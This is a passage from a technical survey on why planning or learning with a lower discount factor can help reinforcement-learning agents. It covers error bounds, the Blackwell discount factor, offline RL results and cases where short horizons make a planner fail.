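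Recent planners restrict their candidates to actions that resemble the training data. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) corrects a robot's existing policy and samples only actions close to the one the policy would take, because implausible actions lead to "exploitable prediction errors". *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a partial guarantee for this approach. On the first candidates a planner samples, the model's average one-step error is at most its error on the training distribution plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidate and training distributions. The guarantee doesn't directly apply after the planner starts refining its candidates. This limits its value, because the failures that Tian and colleagues found on Wall became more common in later rounds of the search.

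### Planning as if some actions will be random

An epsilon-greedy policy takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner look for the best policy of this type. A plan that depends on a long, precise sequence of actions then gets a low score, even if the sequence works perfectly in the model.

The cost of this restriction, which is the first term of their theorem, is at most

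R_max·ε / [ (1 − γ_eval)·(1 − γ_eval(1 − ε)) ]

This bound is almost the same as the truncation term in Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 2 for a planning discount of γ_eval(1 − ε). With ε = 1/11 and γ_eval = 0.99, that discount is 0.9, and the loss is at most 90.9, compared with 90.0 from the truncation term. The two are close because the proof treats all rewards from the first random action onward as zero, as if the task had ended there.

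The bound on the second term improves much less than with a lower discount, because the planner still uses γ_eval and errors can build up over the full horizon. In the earlier example with 100,000 samples of each action in each state, this term would be 116 even if the restriction left only one policy. The loss in that problem can't exceed 100, so the bound is no reason to expect that randomness helps.

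Arumugam and colleagues tested random actions by mixing them into the estimated transitions, using random MDPs and 5 to 50 trajectories as in their test of lower discounts. Intermediate values of ε gave the lowest loss, and the best ε fell as the data increased. They describe the plot as "essentially the mirror image" of the one for the discount factor, and suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon by making future states less predictable.

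The two ends of the plots have to match. At ε = 0 the planner is the ordinary one with a discount of 0.99. At ε = 1 all actions in a state lead to the same predicted distribution of next states, so the planner picks the highest immediate reward, just as it does at γ = 0. In between, the planner uses

T_ε(s, a, s′) = (1 − ε)·T̂(s, a, s′) + ε × (average of T̂(s, a′, s′) over all actions a′)

The mixed-in distribution now depends on the state, though not on the action, so the added term is no longer a constant. The difference is probably small in these random MDPs, because the two actions in a state can together reach 7.5 of the ten states on average, so random behavior leads to a fairly similar mixture from any state. But a random action is much more dangerous at the edge of a cliff than elsewhere, so an epsilon-greedy planner will plan to stay away from the edge.

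### Where the three regularizers differ

In their 2021 comparison, Rathnam and colleagues used this common form to predict which regularizer suits which task. For epsilon-greedy planning, they assumed that rewards depend only on the state, and they had the agent act without randomness once it had a plan.

| Regularizer | Distribution mixed into the model | Mixing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount | The same for all states and actions | The same everywhere |
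| Epsilon-greedy planning | Average over the actions in each state | The same everywhere |
| Uniform prior | Uniform over all states | Smaller where there are more data |

The uniform prior and the lower discount coincide when all counts are equal. Otherwise, Rathnam and colleagues expected the prior to do best in densely connected tasks, where an action can lead almost anywhere. They expected a lower discount to help an agent weigh rewards at different distances, and epsilon-greedy planning to help it avoid disasters. They tested each prediction on one task, with 5,000 datasets per setting:

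- Interconnected Grid has ten states with many connections between them.
- Cliff Walk costs the agent 1 per step and 100 for falling off a cliff on the way to a goal.
- Two Goals, the task from the experiments on state-dependent rewards, has a small reward at one end of a line and a large one at the other.

When the training data came from random actions, all three predictions held, although the differences on Interconnected Grid were small. They held less reliably when some of the data came from the optimal policy, and on Cliff Walk the ranking of the methods reversed. This may be partly because the model assigned a reward of 0.5 to every action without data, which is better than any average reward in the real task. Data from the optimal policy leave more actions untried, so the model contains more of these default rewards.

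Rathnam and colleagues also expected the uniform prior to work best with uneven data, followed by epsilon-greedy planning and then the lower discount. They made the data uneven by collecting it with the optimal policy or by limiting the starting states, but found no clear pattern. Both changes also affect which parts of the task the data cover, so the test did not isolate the effect of unequal counts. The later experiments on random MDPs and River Swim isolated that effect more directly.

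More accurate transition probabilities did not consistently lead to a better policy. This is a problem for the state-action-specific weights, which minimize the error in those probabilities. In River Swim, for example, overestimating the chance of moving right does no harm, because it only makes the correct action look better. Underestimating it, even by a smaller amount, can make the agent turn back toward the small reward.

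## Lower discounts when the value function is the source of error

A lower discount can also help a planner with an exact model, or an agent that learns without a model, because errors in the value function build up over the horizon much as a model's errors do. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), found an example in Tetris, whose rules give the exact probability of every next position. The game has too many positions to list in a table, so they used approximate value iteration, which repeats the usual update but stores the values as a formula based on standard features of the board. The formula cannot fit the value of every position.

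In Tetris, clearing a line counts the same whenever it happens, so the natural discount is 1. With that discount, the player cleared about 4,000 lines per game. With a discount between 0.84 and 0.88, it cleared a little over 20,000, even though the score was not discounted. Those discounts give an effective horizon of six to eight pieces, in games that lasted about 50,000 pieces. The best earlier players from this family of methods cleared about 6,000 lines. These scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparison between discounts is still informative because nothing else changed.

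### Discount error and approximation error

Petrik and Scherrer split the limit on the planning loss into two parts:

planning loss ≤ max over s of [ V(s; π∗, M, γ_eval) − V(s; π_γ, M, γ) ] + max over s of [ V(s; π_γ, M, γ) − V(s; π̂, M, γ) ]

The first part is the discount error, the drop in the optimal value when later rewards count for less. It is at most R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, the same expression as the truncation term in Jiang and colleagues' later theorem. The second part is the approximation error. The standard analysis limits it to 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error that a single round of value iteration introduces. Petrik and Scherrer assume that this one-round error is at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ). Together, this gives

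planning loss ≤ R_max·(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2εγ·R_max / (1 − γ)³

A discount below γ_eval minimizes this bound whenever ε > (1 − γ_eval)² / [2(1 + 2γ_eval)]. The best choice is then

γ = 1 + 2ε − √( 2ε(2ε + 3) )

For ε = 0.01, the formula gives a discount of 0.77. In a task with γ_eval = 0.9 and R_max = 10, the bound on the loss is about 69 at that discount and 180 at γ = 0.9.

The formula favors a lower discount in almost every case. With γ_eval = 0.99, it does so whenever ε exceeds 0.00002, and few approximations are that accurate. The actual loss also can't reach the bound of 180, since no policy in the example is worth more than 100.

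Petrik and Scherrer judged the explanation insufficient because the bound is so loose for discounts near 1. The approximation error can grow at most in proportion to the effective horizon, but the bound grows with the cube of the horizon. They illustrate a similar problem with a two-state task. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the second for a reward of 2, and the second state gives a reward of 2 at every step. Suppose the value estimates are those of an agent that never moves. At a discount of 0.999, the estimate for the first state is off by 1,000, but a standard bound allows an error of up to one million. The bound counts the mistake as if the agent could repeat it at every step, although moving to the second state ends it permanently.

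If the approximation error is instead a constant fraction c of the largest possible value, the two parts add up to

R_max·(h_eval − h + c·h)

where h and h_eval are the effective horizons of the planner and the task. This falls steadily as h grows if c is below 1, so a shorter horizon never improves the bound.

### Sparse rewards

The second explanation depends on how often rewards arrive. A Tetris board is ten squares wide and each piece has four squares, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. If a reward of 1 arrives at most once every q steps, the discount error is at most about

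1/(1 − γ_eval^q) − 1/(1 − γ^q)

plus an allowance for the earliest rewards. Petrik and Scherrer suppose that 0.99 is close enough to the natural discount of 1. Lowering it to 0.89 then costs at most about 36 lines, compared with 91 if every piece could clear one. The value function's errors, however, can arise at every step, so a lower discount reduces them as much as it would with frequent rewards.

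If the approximation error is at most ε/(1 − γ), this reduction is 91ε, and the lower discount improves the bound once ε exceeds 0.4. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.4 allows an error of 40, which is about the discounted number of lines a player can clear. The bounds therefore favor the lower discount only when the error could be about as large as the value being approximated. They suggest why a lower discount helps but do not explain a fivefold gain.

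### The penalty implicit in a lower discount

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values directly from observed transitions, without a model. After each transition, it moves the estimate for the current state toward the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is the step size. Amit and colleagues proved that lowering the discount in this update produces exactly the same estimates as keeping γ_eval and penalizing large values. The loss for each transition is then

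½·[ (γ_eval/γ)·r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) ]² + λ·V(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ)

The algorithm treats V(s′) as fixed when it computes the gradient, and its step size is α·γ/γ_eval. The proof multiplies the bracket in the original update by γ_eval/γ and divides the step size by the same factor. The bracket then subtracts (γ_eval/γ)·V(s), which is slightly more than one V(s), and the excess is the gradient of the penalty. Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.9 makes rewards 10% larger and gives λ = 0.05. Scaling all rewards equally does not affect which policy is best, so the regularization comes from the penalty. The penalty pulls every estimate toward zero, which shrinks the differences between states, including those due to chance.

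The penalty resembles L2 regularization, which penalizes the squares of a model's parameters. The two penalties are the same if the agent keeps a table with one value per state and the data cover all states equally. Otherwise, a lower discount penalizes the values of frequently visited states more and does not penalize the values of states without data. The penalty and the influence of the data both grow with the number of visits, so more data does not reduce the penalty's relative effect. The same is true of the prior that a lower discount implies in a learned model.

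Amit and colleagues compared a lower discount with L2 regularization on four-by-four grids with random transition probabilities. With few trajectories, a lower discount considerably reduced the error in the estimated values of a fixed policy, and L2 regularization did about as well. The results were similar when they compared only the ranking of the states. The form of the penalty suggests that a lower discount should help less when some states dominate the data. That happened in tests with 400 sampled transitions, but L2 regularization became less effective in the same way.

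Both methods also helped more when the mixing time (the number of steps for which the starting position matters) was long, because two 50-step trajectories then represent the grid less well and the estimates vary more between datasets. When the agent used its estimates to improve its policy over five rounds, the two methods again performed similarly, and combining them could do considerably better.

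### Averaging values with a constant

Rathnam and colleagues derived a related result for agents that learn action values. With the task's own discount, they use the update

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ_eval·E[ max over a′ of ( (1 − ε)·Q(s′, a′) + ε·Q_reg ) ]

where Q_reg is any constant and ε = (γ_eval − γ)/γ_eval. As in the distorted model, the constant changes no decision, so the best policy is the one for the lower discount γ. An agent with a lower discount therefore acts as if all next states were closer in value than its data imply. Amit and colleagues' penalty pulls values toward zero, but here the constant can be anything.

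Separate weights for each state and action, which improved planning with a learned model, did poorly here, even when Rathnam and colleagues used the true action values to choose them. Their method minimizes the error in each value separately, which tends to push the weights to 0 or 1. If all the estimates are too high, the best weight is 1 for an estimate above the average and 0 for one below it. The agent can then no longer distinguish among its best options, although overestimating every value by the same amount would have done no harm.

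### Neural networks as value functions

A lower discount can also help when a neural network estimates the values. Amit and colleagues used TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, to train simulated robots for at most 200,000 time steps, and judged the policies by their undiscounted reward. Discounts around 0.99 did well with 200,000 steps, and lower discounts generally did better with fewer steps. L2 regularization helped more than a lower discount on some tasks and less on others.

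Scarce data cannot fully explain why lower discounts help. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) studied PPO, an algorithm that keeps collecting new data as it learns. The objective was the undiscounted reward, but the best of the five discounts tried for the critic was always below 1.

One possible reason is noise, since with a discount of 1 the critic's training target can be the sum of up to 1,000 random rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched to one-step TD targets, which are less noisy, but discounts below 1 still did better. They then had the critic average over extra actions tried from each visited state, which should reduce the noise further. Adding these actions did little harm at a discount of 0.99, but at 1 it significantly reduced performance in four of six tasks. Because the extra actions led to states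 on which the critic had not trained, the drop suggests that a network generalizes less well to new states when it must predict rewards over a longer horizon.

A low discount can also make a value function harder to learn. Suppose the only reward is 1 at a goal and the discount is 0.5. The last step to the goal raises the value from 0.5 to 1, but a step toward the goal from ten steps away raises it only from 0.001 to 0.002. A network with errors of 0.01 could guide the agent only near the goal.

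Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) argue in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* that low discounts give poor results because the size of such differences varies from state to state, rather than because the differences are too small, which is the usual explanation. Their method learns values on a logarithmic scale, where the two steps in the example are equally large, and it allowed agents to use lower discounts. Some of the harm from a short horizon may therefore come from how the network represents values rather than from neglecting distant rewards.

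### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to check whether it has overestimated its value. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider two uses of a lower discount in this setting. One is to add it to an algorithm that already lowers uncertain values. For tasks whose transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, they prove that, with high probability,

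planning loss ≤ [2c·R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √( C·d³·ζ / N ) + truncation term

Here N is the number of transitions, c is a constant and ζ is a logarithmic factor. C measures how poorly the data cover the situations that the optimal policy encounters. Raising the discount reduces one term and increases the other, as it does for a planner with a learned model. More data favor a higher discount, and poor coverage favors a lower one.

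Hu and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. Each training set had 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and up to 100 fragments of random behavior. The table gives scores for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data. Scores range roughly from 0 to 100.

| Random fragments | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 | Walker2d, γ = 0.99 | Walker2d, γ = 0.95 | HalfCheetah, γ = 0.99 | HalfCheetah, γ = 0.95 |
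|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The training sets with random fragments still contained 50 good trajectories, so a shortage of good data does not explain the collapse at γ = 0.99 on Hopper and Walker2d. The lower discount prevented the collapse, but it reduced the Walker2d score by about ten points when there were no random fragments. It made little difference on HalfCheetah. Each score averages only three runs. In further tests, the best discount was higher when there were more good trajectories and when training pushed the policy more strongly toward the recorded actions.

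A lower discount can also replace other restraints entirely, which Hu and colleagues justify by its equivalence to worst-case planning. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 raised the score from 4 to 97 for manipulating a pen and from 66 to 101 for hammering a nail, but it did not help the hand relocate a ball. The discount was not the only restraint in these tests, because the agents combined 50 value networks, and the same paper lists such ensembles among the conservative methods. A test on HalfCheetah used only two networks, so it better isolates the effect of the discount. Lowering the discount there raised the score on the moderately good data from 49 to 65. Hu and colleagues concede that specialized offline algorithms do better, and suggest that a single discount for all states and actions is too coarse.

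They also disagree with Petrik and Scherrer about sparse rewards, expecting such rewards to favor a higher discount. When an agent earns a reward only at a goal, all values are small. In their analysis, the estimation errors shrink with the values, while Petrik and Scherrer assume that the errors stay the same size. But in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the lower discount did better in the largest maze, scoring 46 at 0.98 and 38 at 0.99. The difference was within the margin of error in the smallest maze, and two neighboring discounts are too few to settle the question.

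### Large networks and multi-step returns

Larger networks do not remove the errors that a lower discount is meant to limit. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on up to a billion transitions from four difficult simulated robot tasks, using models with up to 591 million parameters. Standard methods often stopped improving far short of full success, although they did well on versions with fewer objects.

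To isolate the cause, Park and colleagues used a combination-lock task with up to 4,096 states in a row. The correct action moves the agent forward, and a wrong one returns it to the start. One-step TD learning fitted its own training targets about as well as a version that added up 64 observed rewards before using a learned value. But the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

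These results show that value errors over long horizons persist in large networks, but they don't show whether lowering the discount still helps. Park and colleagues tried nine other remedies on the robot tasks but did not try lowering the discount. A lower discount would probably have been impractical there, because a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its weight with their discount of 0.999 but would keep only 0.004% with 0.99.

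Smaller experiments confirm that the discount still affects performance, though lower is not always better. *DEAS* (2025) presents an offline method that chooses sequences of actions and uses separate discounts within and between them. Tuning the discount within sequences was essential to its performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it ran. Discounts of 0.9998 and 1 were the most robust on three of four problem sizes when the reward was suitably scaled, but higher discounts made the results worse with another reward function.

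Of the remedies Park and colleagues tried, relying on fewer learned values worked best. An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and uses a learned value for the rest. With n = 50, the estimate for a state 1,000 steps from the goal depends on a chain of 20 learned values instead of 1,000, while the discount on the reward at the goal stays the same. This improved results on many of the tasks, but on the hardest one, moving eight cubes, agents had little success unless they also broke the task into subgoals. The n-step return assumes that the recorded behavior is close to optimal over short stretches, because it includes the n recorded rewards without correction.

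A λ-return is a weighted average of n-step returns of all lengths, where λ sets how much weight the longer ones get. Rathnam and colleagues show that removing the learned values from it leaves the ordinary return with a discount of γ_eval·λ. Lowering the discount thus removes both the errors in the learned values and their information about distant rewards. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the learned values and use a multi-step method of this family for offline learning. Its estimates settle closer to the values of the policy that collected the data, which restrains the agent without a lower discount. It consistently outperformed one-step methods on D4RL.

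Dropping all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps is riskier than either approach. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a task in which a greedy action earns 1 at each of the first H + 1 steps but leads to a penalty M right after them. A learner that counts only the rewards from those steps will always be greedy, however large the penalty and however much data it has. A lower discount still gives the penalty some weight. With H = 10, being greedy throughout is a mistake if M is above 11, and a planner with a discount of 0.9 would avoid it once M exceeded about 22.

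## When a short horizon costs little and when it fails

A lower discount factor can reduce the return even when the model is perfect. This reduction is the bias, V(π∗) − V(π_γ), in Lefebvre and Durand's split of the planning loss. In some tasks the bias is zero over a wide range of discount factors. In others, a planner with a perfect model and a low discount factor never reaches a goal five steps away.

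### How a small change in the discount changes the plan

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 10. Waiting is better if 10γ¹⁰ > 1, which holds when γ is above about 0.794. A planner with γ = 0.79 values the delayed reward at 0.95 and takes the 1. A planner with γ = 0.80 values it at 1.07 and waits. If the task's own discount is 0.99, waiting is worth 9.04, so the first planner loses 8.04 and the second loses nothing. The bias from planning with a lower discount therefore jumps only when the policy changes.

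The effective horizon at the threshold is only 4.9 steps, about half the wait, because a reward of 10 is still worth more than 1 after heavy discounting. Smaller delayed rewards need longer horizons:

| Reward after ten steps | Discount needed to wait | Effective horizon | Undiscounted loss from not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 2.7 | 99 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 14.9 | 1 |
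| 1.1 | 0.991 | 105 | 0.1 |

In this example, the choice that needs the longest horizon also loses the least reward if the agent gets it wrong, but only because each reward arrives once. If the agent instead chooses between 1 per step from now on and 1.1 per step starting in ten steps, the threshold for the planning discount is still 0.991. With a task discount of 0.999, choosing the immediate rewards loses 89 out of a possible discounted total of about 1,089.

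### The Blackwell discount factor

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the discounts from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates this standard result. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) calls the start of the last segment the Blackwell discount factor, γ_bw. Any policy that is optimal for a discount above γ_bw is also optimal for every higher discount below 1.

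The proof that γ_bw exists compares two policies at a time. For a fixed policy and starting state, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between two policies' values. This difference is either always zero or zero at only finitely many discount factors, and it can change sign only at those zeros. The largest of these zeros, over all pairs of policies and all states, is below 1, and the ranking of policies at each state stays the same for all discount factors between it and 1.

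If the task's discount is above the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw, planning in a perfect model with any discount between the two loses no value. Because the bias is already zero in this range, Lefebvre and Durand argue that only the variance is left to consider when raising the planning discount further. The plan may still change as the discount rises, because the learned model has its own Blackwell discount factor, which may be higher than γ_bw.

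Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper bound on γ_bw for any MDP whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, using the minimum distance between the roots of a polynomial. No single bound well below 1 could cover all tasks. If the reward of 10 arrives after 1,000 steps instead of ten, the threshold rises from 0.794 to 0.998. Even when γ_bw is high, a lower discount factor may lose little reward, because the last change in the optimal policy as γ increases may be between two nearly equal actions or in a state the agent seldom visits.

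Mild discounting can even help when several policies are equally good without it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the shortest of the most accurate ones. Suppose one policy always gives the right answer after 20 steps, and another does so 90% of the time after 10. A discounted planner chooses the more accurate policy if γ¹⁰ > 0.9, or γ > 0.9895. If both policies are always right, it chooses the faster one for any γ between 0 and 1.

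### Value-function variation and action variation

Truncation terms like the one in Theorem 2 depend only on the largest reward and the two discounts. Jiang, Singh and Tewari looked for properties of a task that make a short horizon cheaper than this. Two of them are:

- Value-function variation, κ, is the largest difference between the optimal values of any two states under the planning discount.
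- Action variation is twice the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Below, η stands for half of it.

A shop that receives its orders overnight might lose two days' profit if it starts with empty shelves, and then return to normal. The value-function variation is then two days' profit, however far ahead the owner plans. The action variation is at its maximum, because ordering nothing and ordering 100 units lead to different stock levels. For a robot next to a cliff, both quantities may be at their maximum, because the robot can lose all future reward with one wrong step.

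The resulting bound is

bias ≤ κ·η·(γ_eval − γ) / [ (1 − γ_eval)·(1 − γ_eval(1 − η)) ]

Its proof uses the same kind of overlap argument as Lobel and Parr's. Raising the discount from γ to γ_eval gives extra weight to the states an agent reaches after one or more steps. After k steps, two policies' distributions over states can differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ. This difference matters only to the extent that the states differ in value, and they differ by at most κ.

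With γ = 0.9, γ_eval = 0.99 and a maximum profit of 1 per day, the truncation term is 90. The bound is 18 for the shop, but for the robot it is also 90. Most of the improvement comes from κ. A small action variation reduces the bound much less, unless it is tiny. The bound falls by only 8% if changing the action moves at most 10% of the probability, and by half if it moves at most 1%. If the action variation is zero, the agent can't affect future states, so it can take the best immediate reward.

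Lefebvre and Durand give recommender systems as an example where such short-sighted choices are justified if current recommendations do not affect later outcomes. They attribute this to low value-function variation (κ), but low action variation explains it better. Some customers may be worth far more than others, which makes κ large, but this doesn't matter if no recommendation changes who arrives next.

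The bound is still loose. In the choice between 1 now and 10 later, with γ = 0.79 and γ_eval = 0.99, the bound is 200, while the actual loss is 8.04. At γ = 0.80, the bound is 190, although the planner loses nothing.

### Adding the model's errors

Lefebvre and Durand improved the bound by calculating the action variation only over states where the short-horizon policy and the Blackwell-optimal policy choose different actions. If the two policies agree everywhere, the bound is zero. In the example, it drops from 200 to 0 at the threshold, where the real loss also drops to zero. But computing the bound requires knowing both policies, which is already enough to calculate the loss directly.

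They also bounded the variance, the additional loss from planning in M̂ instead of M. Taking γ_bw as the task's discount, they prove that

planning loss ≤ κ·[(γ_bw − γ)/(1 − γ_bw)]·[ f(η₁) + f(η₂) ] + ε̂·(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_bw)

where f(η) = η / (1 − γ_bw(1 − η)). Here η₁ is half the action variation over states where the horizon changes the policy, and η₂ is the same quantity over states where the model's errors change it. The last term contains ε̂, the loss due to those errors under the planning discount. The bound multiplies it by the ratio of the two effective horizons, because a mistake that looks small to a short-horizon planner may have consequences for much longer.

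This bound is tighter than the corresponding one from Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues if

ε̂ + κ·[ f(η₁) + f(η₂) ] ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the largest possible value under the planning discount. Unless actions have very little influence, each f is close to 1, so the optimal values of different states must differ by less than about half that maximum. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.9, γ_bw = 0.99, κ = 2, ε̂ = 1 and both η at 0.5, the new bound is 46 and the old one is 91. Lefebvre and Durand found that the condition held in roughly 80% to 100% of random MDPs, depending on the discount and the number of samples.

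### When the agent cannot see the whole state

In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation that may not identify the current state. Lefebvre and Durand argue that short horizons do less harm in such tasks. An agent that can't tell two states apart has to average over them, and averages differ less than the individual states do. They prove that the action variation between observations, or between summaries of past observations, is never greater than between the underlying states. The same is roughly true of the value-function variation if the agent's policy remains nearly optimal in the underlying states. Reducing these variations lowers the upper bound on the bias from a short horizon, but not necessarily the bias itself.

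One test of the argument used 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, grouping the states into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and planning with a short horizon lost less value. However, even with full observability and γ = 0, the average bias was no more than about 4% of the optimal value, so looking ahead had little benefit in these tasks anyway.

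The grouping also assumes that all states behind an observation are equally likely, whatever the agent does, which can hide the benefit of planning. Suppose a worker can't tell whether a machine is in good condition or worn. Running it fast earns 0.9 if it is good and 0.3 if it is worn, and always leaves it worn. Running it carefully earns 0.6 if it is good and 0.2 if it is worn, and always leaves it good. With equal weights, fast running averages 0.6 and careful running 0.4, so fast running looks better in the grouped model at every discount. But after the first step, always running the machine fast actually earns 0.3 per step, while always running it carefully earns 0.6. A short horizon adds no bias in the grouped model, but only because the model omits the long-term effect of the worker's choices.

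A second experiment used Cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Lefebvre and Durand trained ten PPO agents for each combination of five discounts and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, a lower discount could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every discount. Lefebvre and Durand attribute the result for moderate noise to a smaller bias. But the experiment does not rule out another explanation, because noise also makes values harder to learn, and a lower discount can help with that even if the bias is unchanged.

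### A planner that never reaches its goal

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which discounting can keep a robot from reaching its goal. The robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. It can move one step left or right, and a move from position x costs x + 1. Going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, after which the robot stops and incurs no further cost. If it keeps pushing left against the end of the line, it stays at 0 and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever.

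With a discount of γ, staying costs 1/(1 − γ) in total. The planner prefers this to reaching the goal if

1/(1 − γ) < 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

which is true for every discount between 0 and about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, staying appears to cost 10 and going to the goal 11.4. The robot never moves, and its undiscounted cost is infinite. Its model is exact and its effective horizon is ten steps, twice the distance to the goal. If it started at position 2, it would go to the goal, but from position 1 it would turn back.

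The failure depends on costs that rise toward the goal. If every step had the same cost, going to the goal would have the lower total discounted cost at any discount factor above 0, because the robot would incur no further costs once it arrived. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can reach a goal but can also cycle without reaching it, some combination of costs and discount factor makes cycling optimal. They choose the costs to produce this result, so the proof doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

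For fixed positive costs and finitely many states, a discount close enough to 1 always solves the problem, because the discounted cost of an endless cycle grows without limit as the discount approaches 1. Georgiev and colleagues consider this unreliable and recommend minimizing the undiscounted cost, with an action that ends the task at the goal. They assume the planner's model is correct. With a learned model, removing the discount would also remove its protection against errors in distant predictions.

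### A preference that reverses twice

Lengthening the horizon doesn't always bring the plan closer to the right one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a task in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ².

| Planning discount γ | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
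|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |

The planner's choice changes at γ values of about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted planner ignores both the gain and the later penalty, and a far-sighted one counts both almost fully. In between, the planner counts enough of the gain to pursue it but gives too little weight to the penalty, which is the kind of delayed harm that matters for safety arguments. If the task's discount is 0.99, the right branch is worth 0.5, and a planner with γ = 0.5 loses 9.5 while one with γ = 0.1 loses nothing.

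The planning loss can therefore have more than one minimum as γ varies, even with a perfect model. The difference between the branches' rewards, right minus left, is −10, then 50, then −50. By Descartes' rule of signs, the preference can reverse at most once per sign change as γ increases. The choice between 1 now and 10 later has one sign change, so the preference can reverse only once, but a task where gains and losses alternate could have many reversals.

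In less artificial tasks, Samiei and colleagues found that the best horizon depended on where the rewards were. Their agents learned without a model to collect 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. A discount factor of 0.938, or an effective horizon of 16 steps, worked best when the clusters were compact. When the rewards were more spread out, the best was 0.969, or 32 steps. Having fewer rewards also favored higher discount factors. In Tetris, by contrast, Petrik and Scherrer argued that infrequent rewards make a lower discount factor less harmful. The effect of lowering it probably depends on whether an agent has to choose between nearby and distant rewards, as it does on the grid, and not just on how often rewards arrive.

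### Another meaning of "effective horizon"

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use the term for a measure of how hard it is to find the optimal policy by random exploration. They define it through a simple algorithm that repeats three steps until the end of an episode:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
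2. After each sequence, continue with random actions to the end of the episode. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
3. Commit to the first action of the best sequence and move on to the next time step.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of actions. If the effective horizon is H and each episode lasts T steps, the algorithm needs T²·Aᴴ steps of experience.

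Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon can differ greatly from 1/(1 − γ_bw), although Lefebvre and Durand describe the two as closely similar. Suppose that only one sequence of T actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing. With a perfect model, a planner finds that sequence at any discount factor above 0, so γ_bw is 0 and 1/(1 − γ_bw) is one step. Random exploration almost never finds the sequence, so the effective horizon is about T. The effective horizon is the shorter of the two if an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 1,000 steps. Simulating each option once is enough to identify the better one, so the effective horizon is 1, but 1/(1 − γ_bw) is about 435.

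Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the effective horizon for 155 deterministic tasks, taken from Atari games and other common benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for a prediction based on episode length.

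These results suggest that many tasks require little exhaustive search, but they are not evidence for a low discount factor, because the random continuations run to the end of the episode and all rewards are counted without discounting. The measure also requires a complete table of the task's states, and Laidlaw and colleagues leave extending it to tasks with random transitions for future work.

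## Search depth and the length of simulated rollouts

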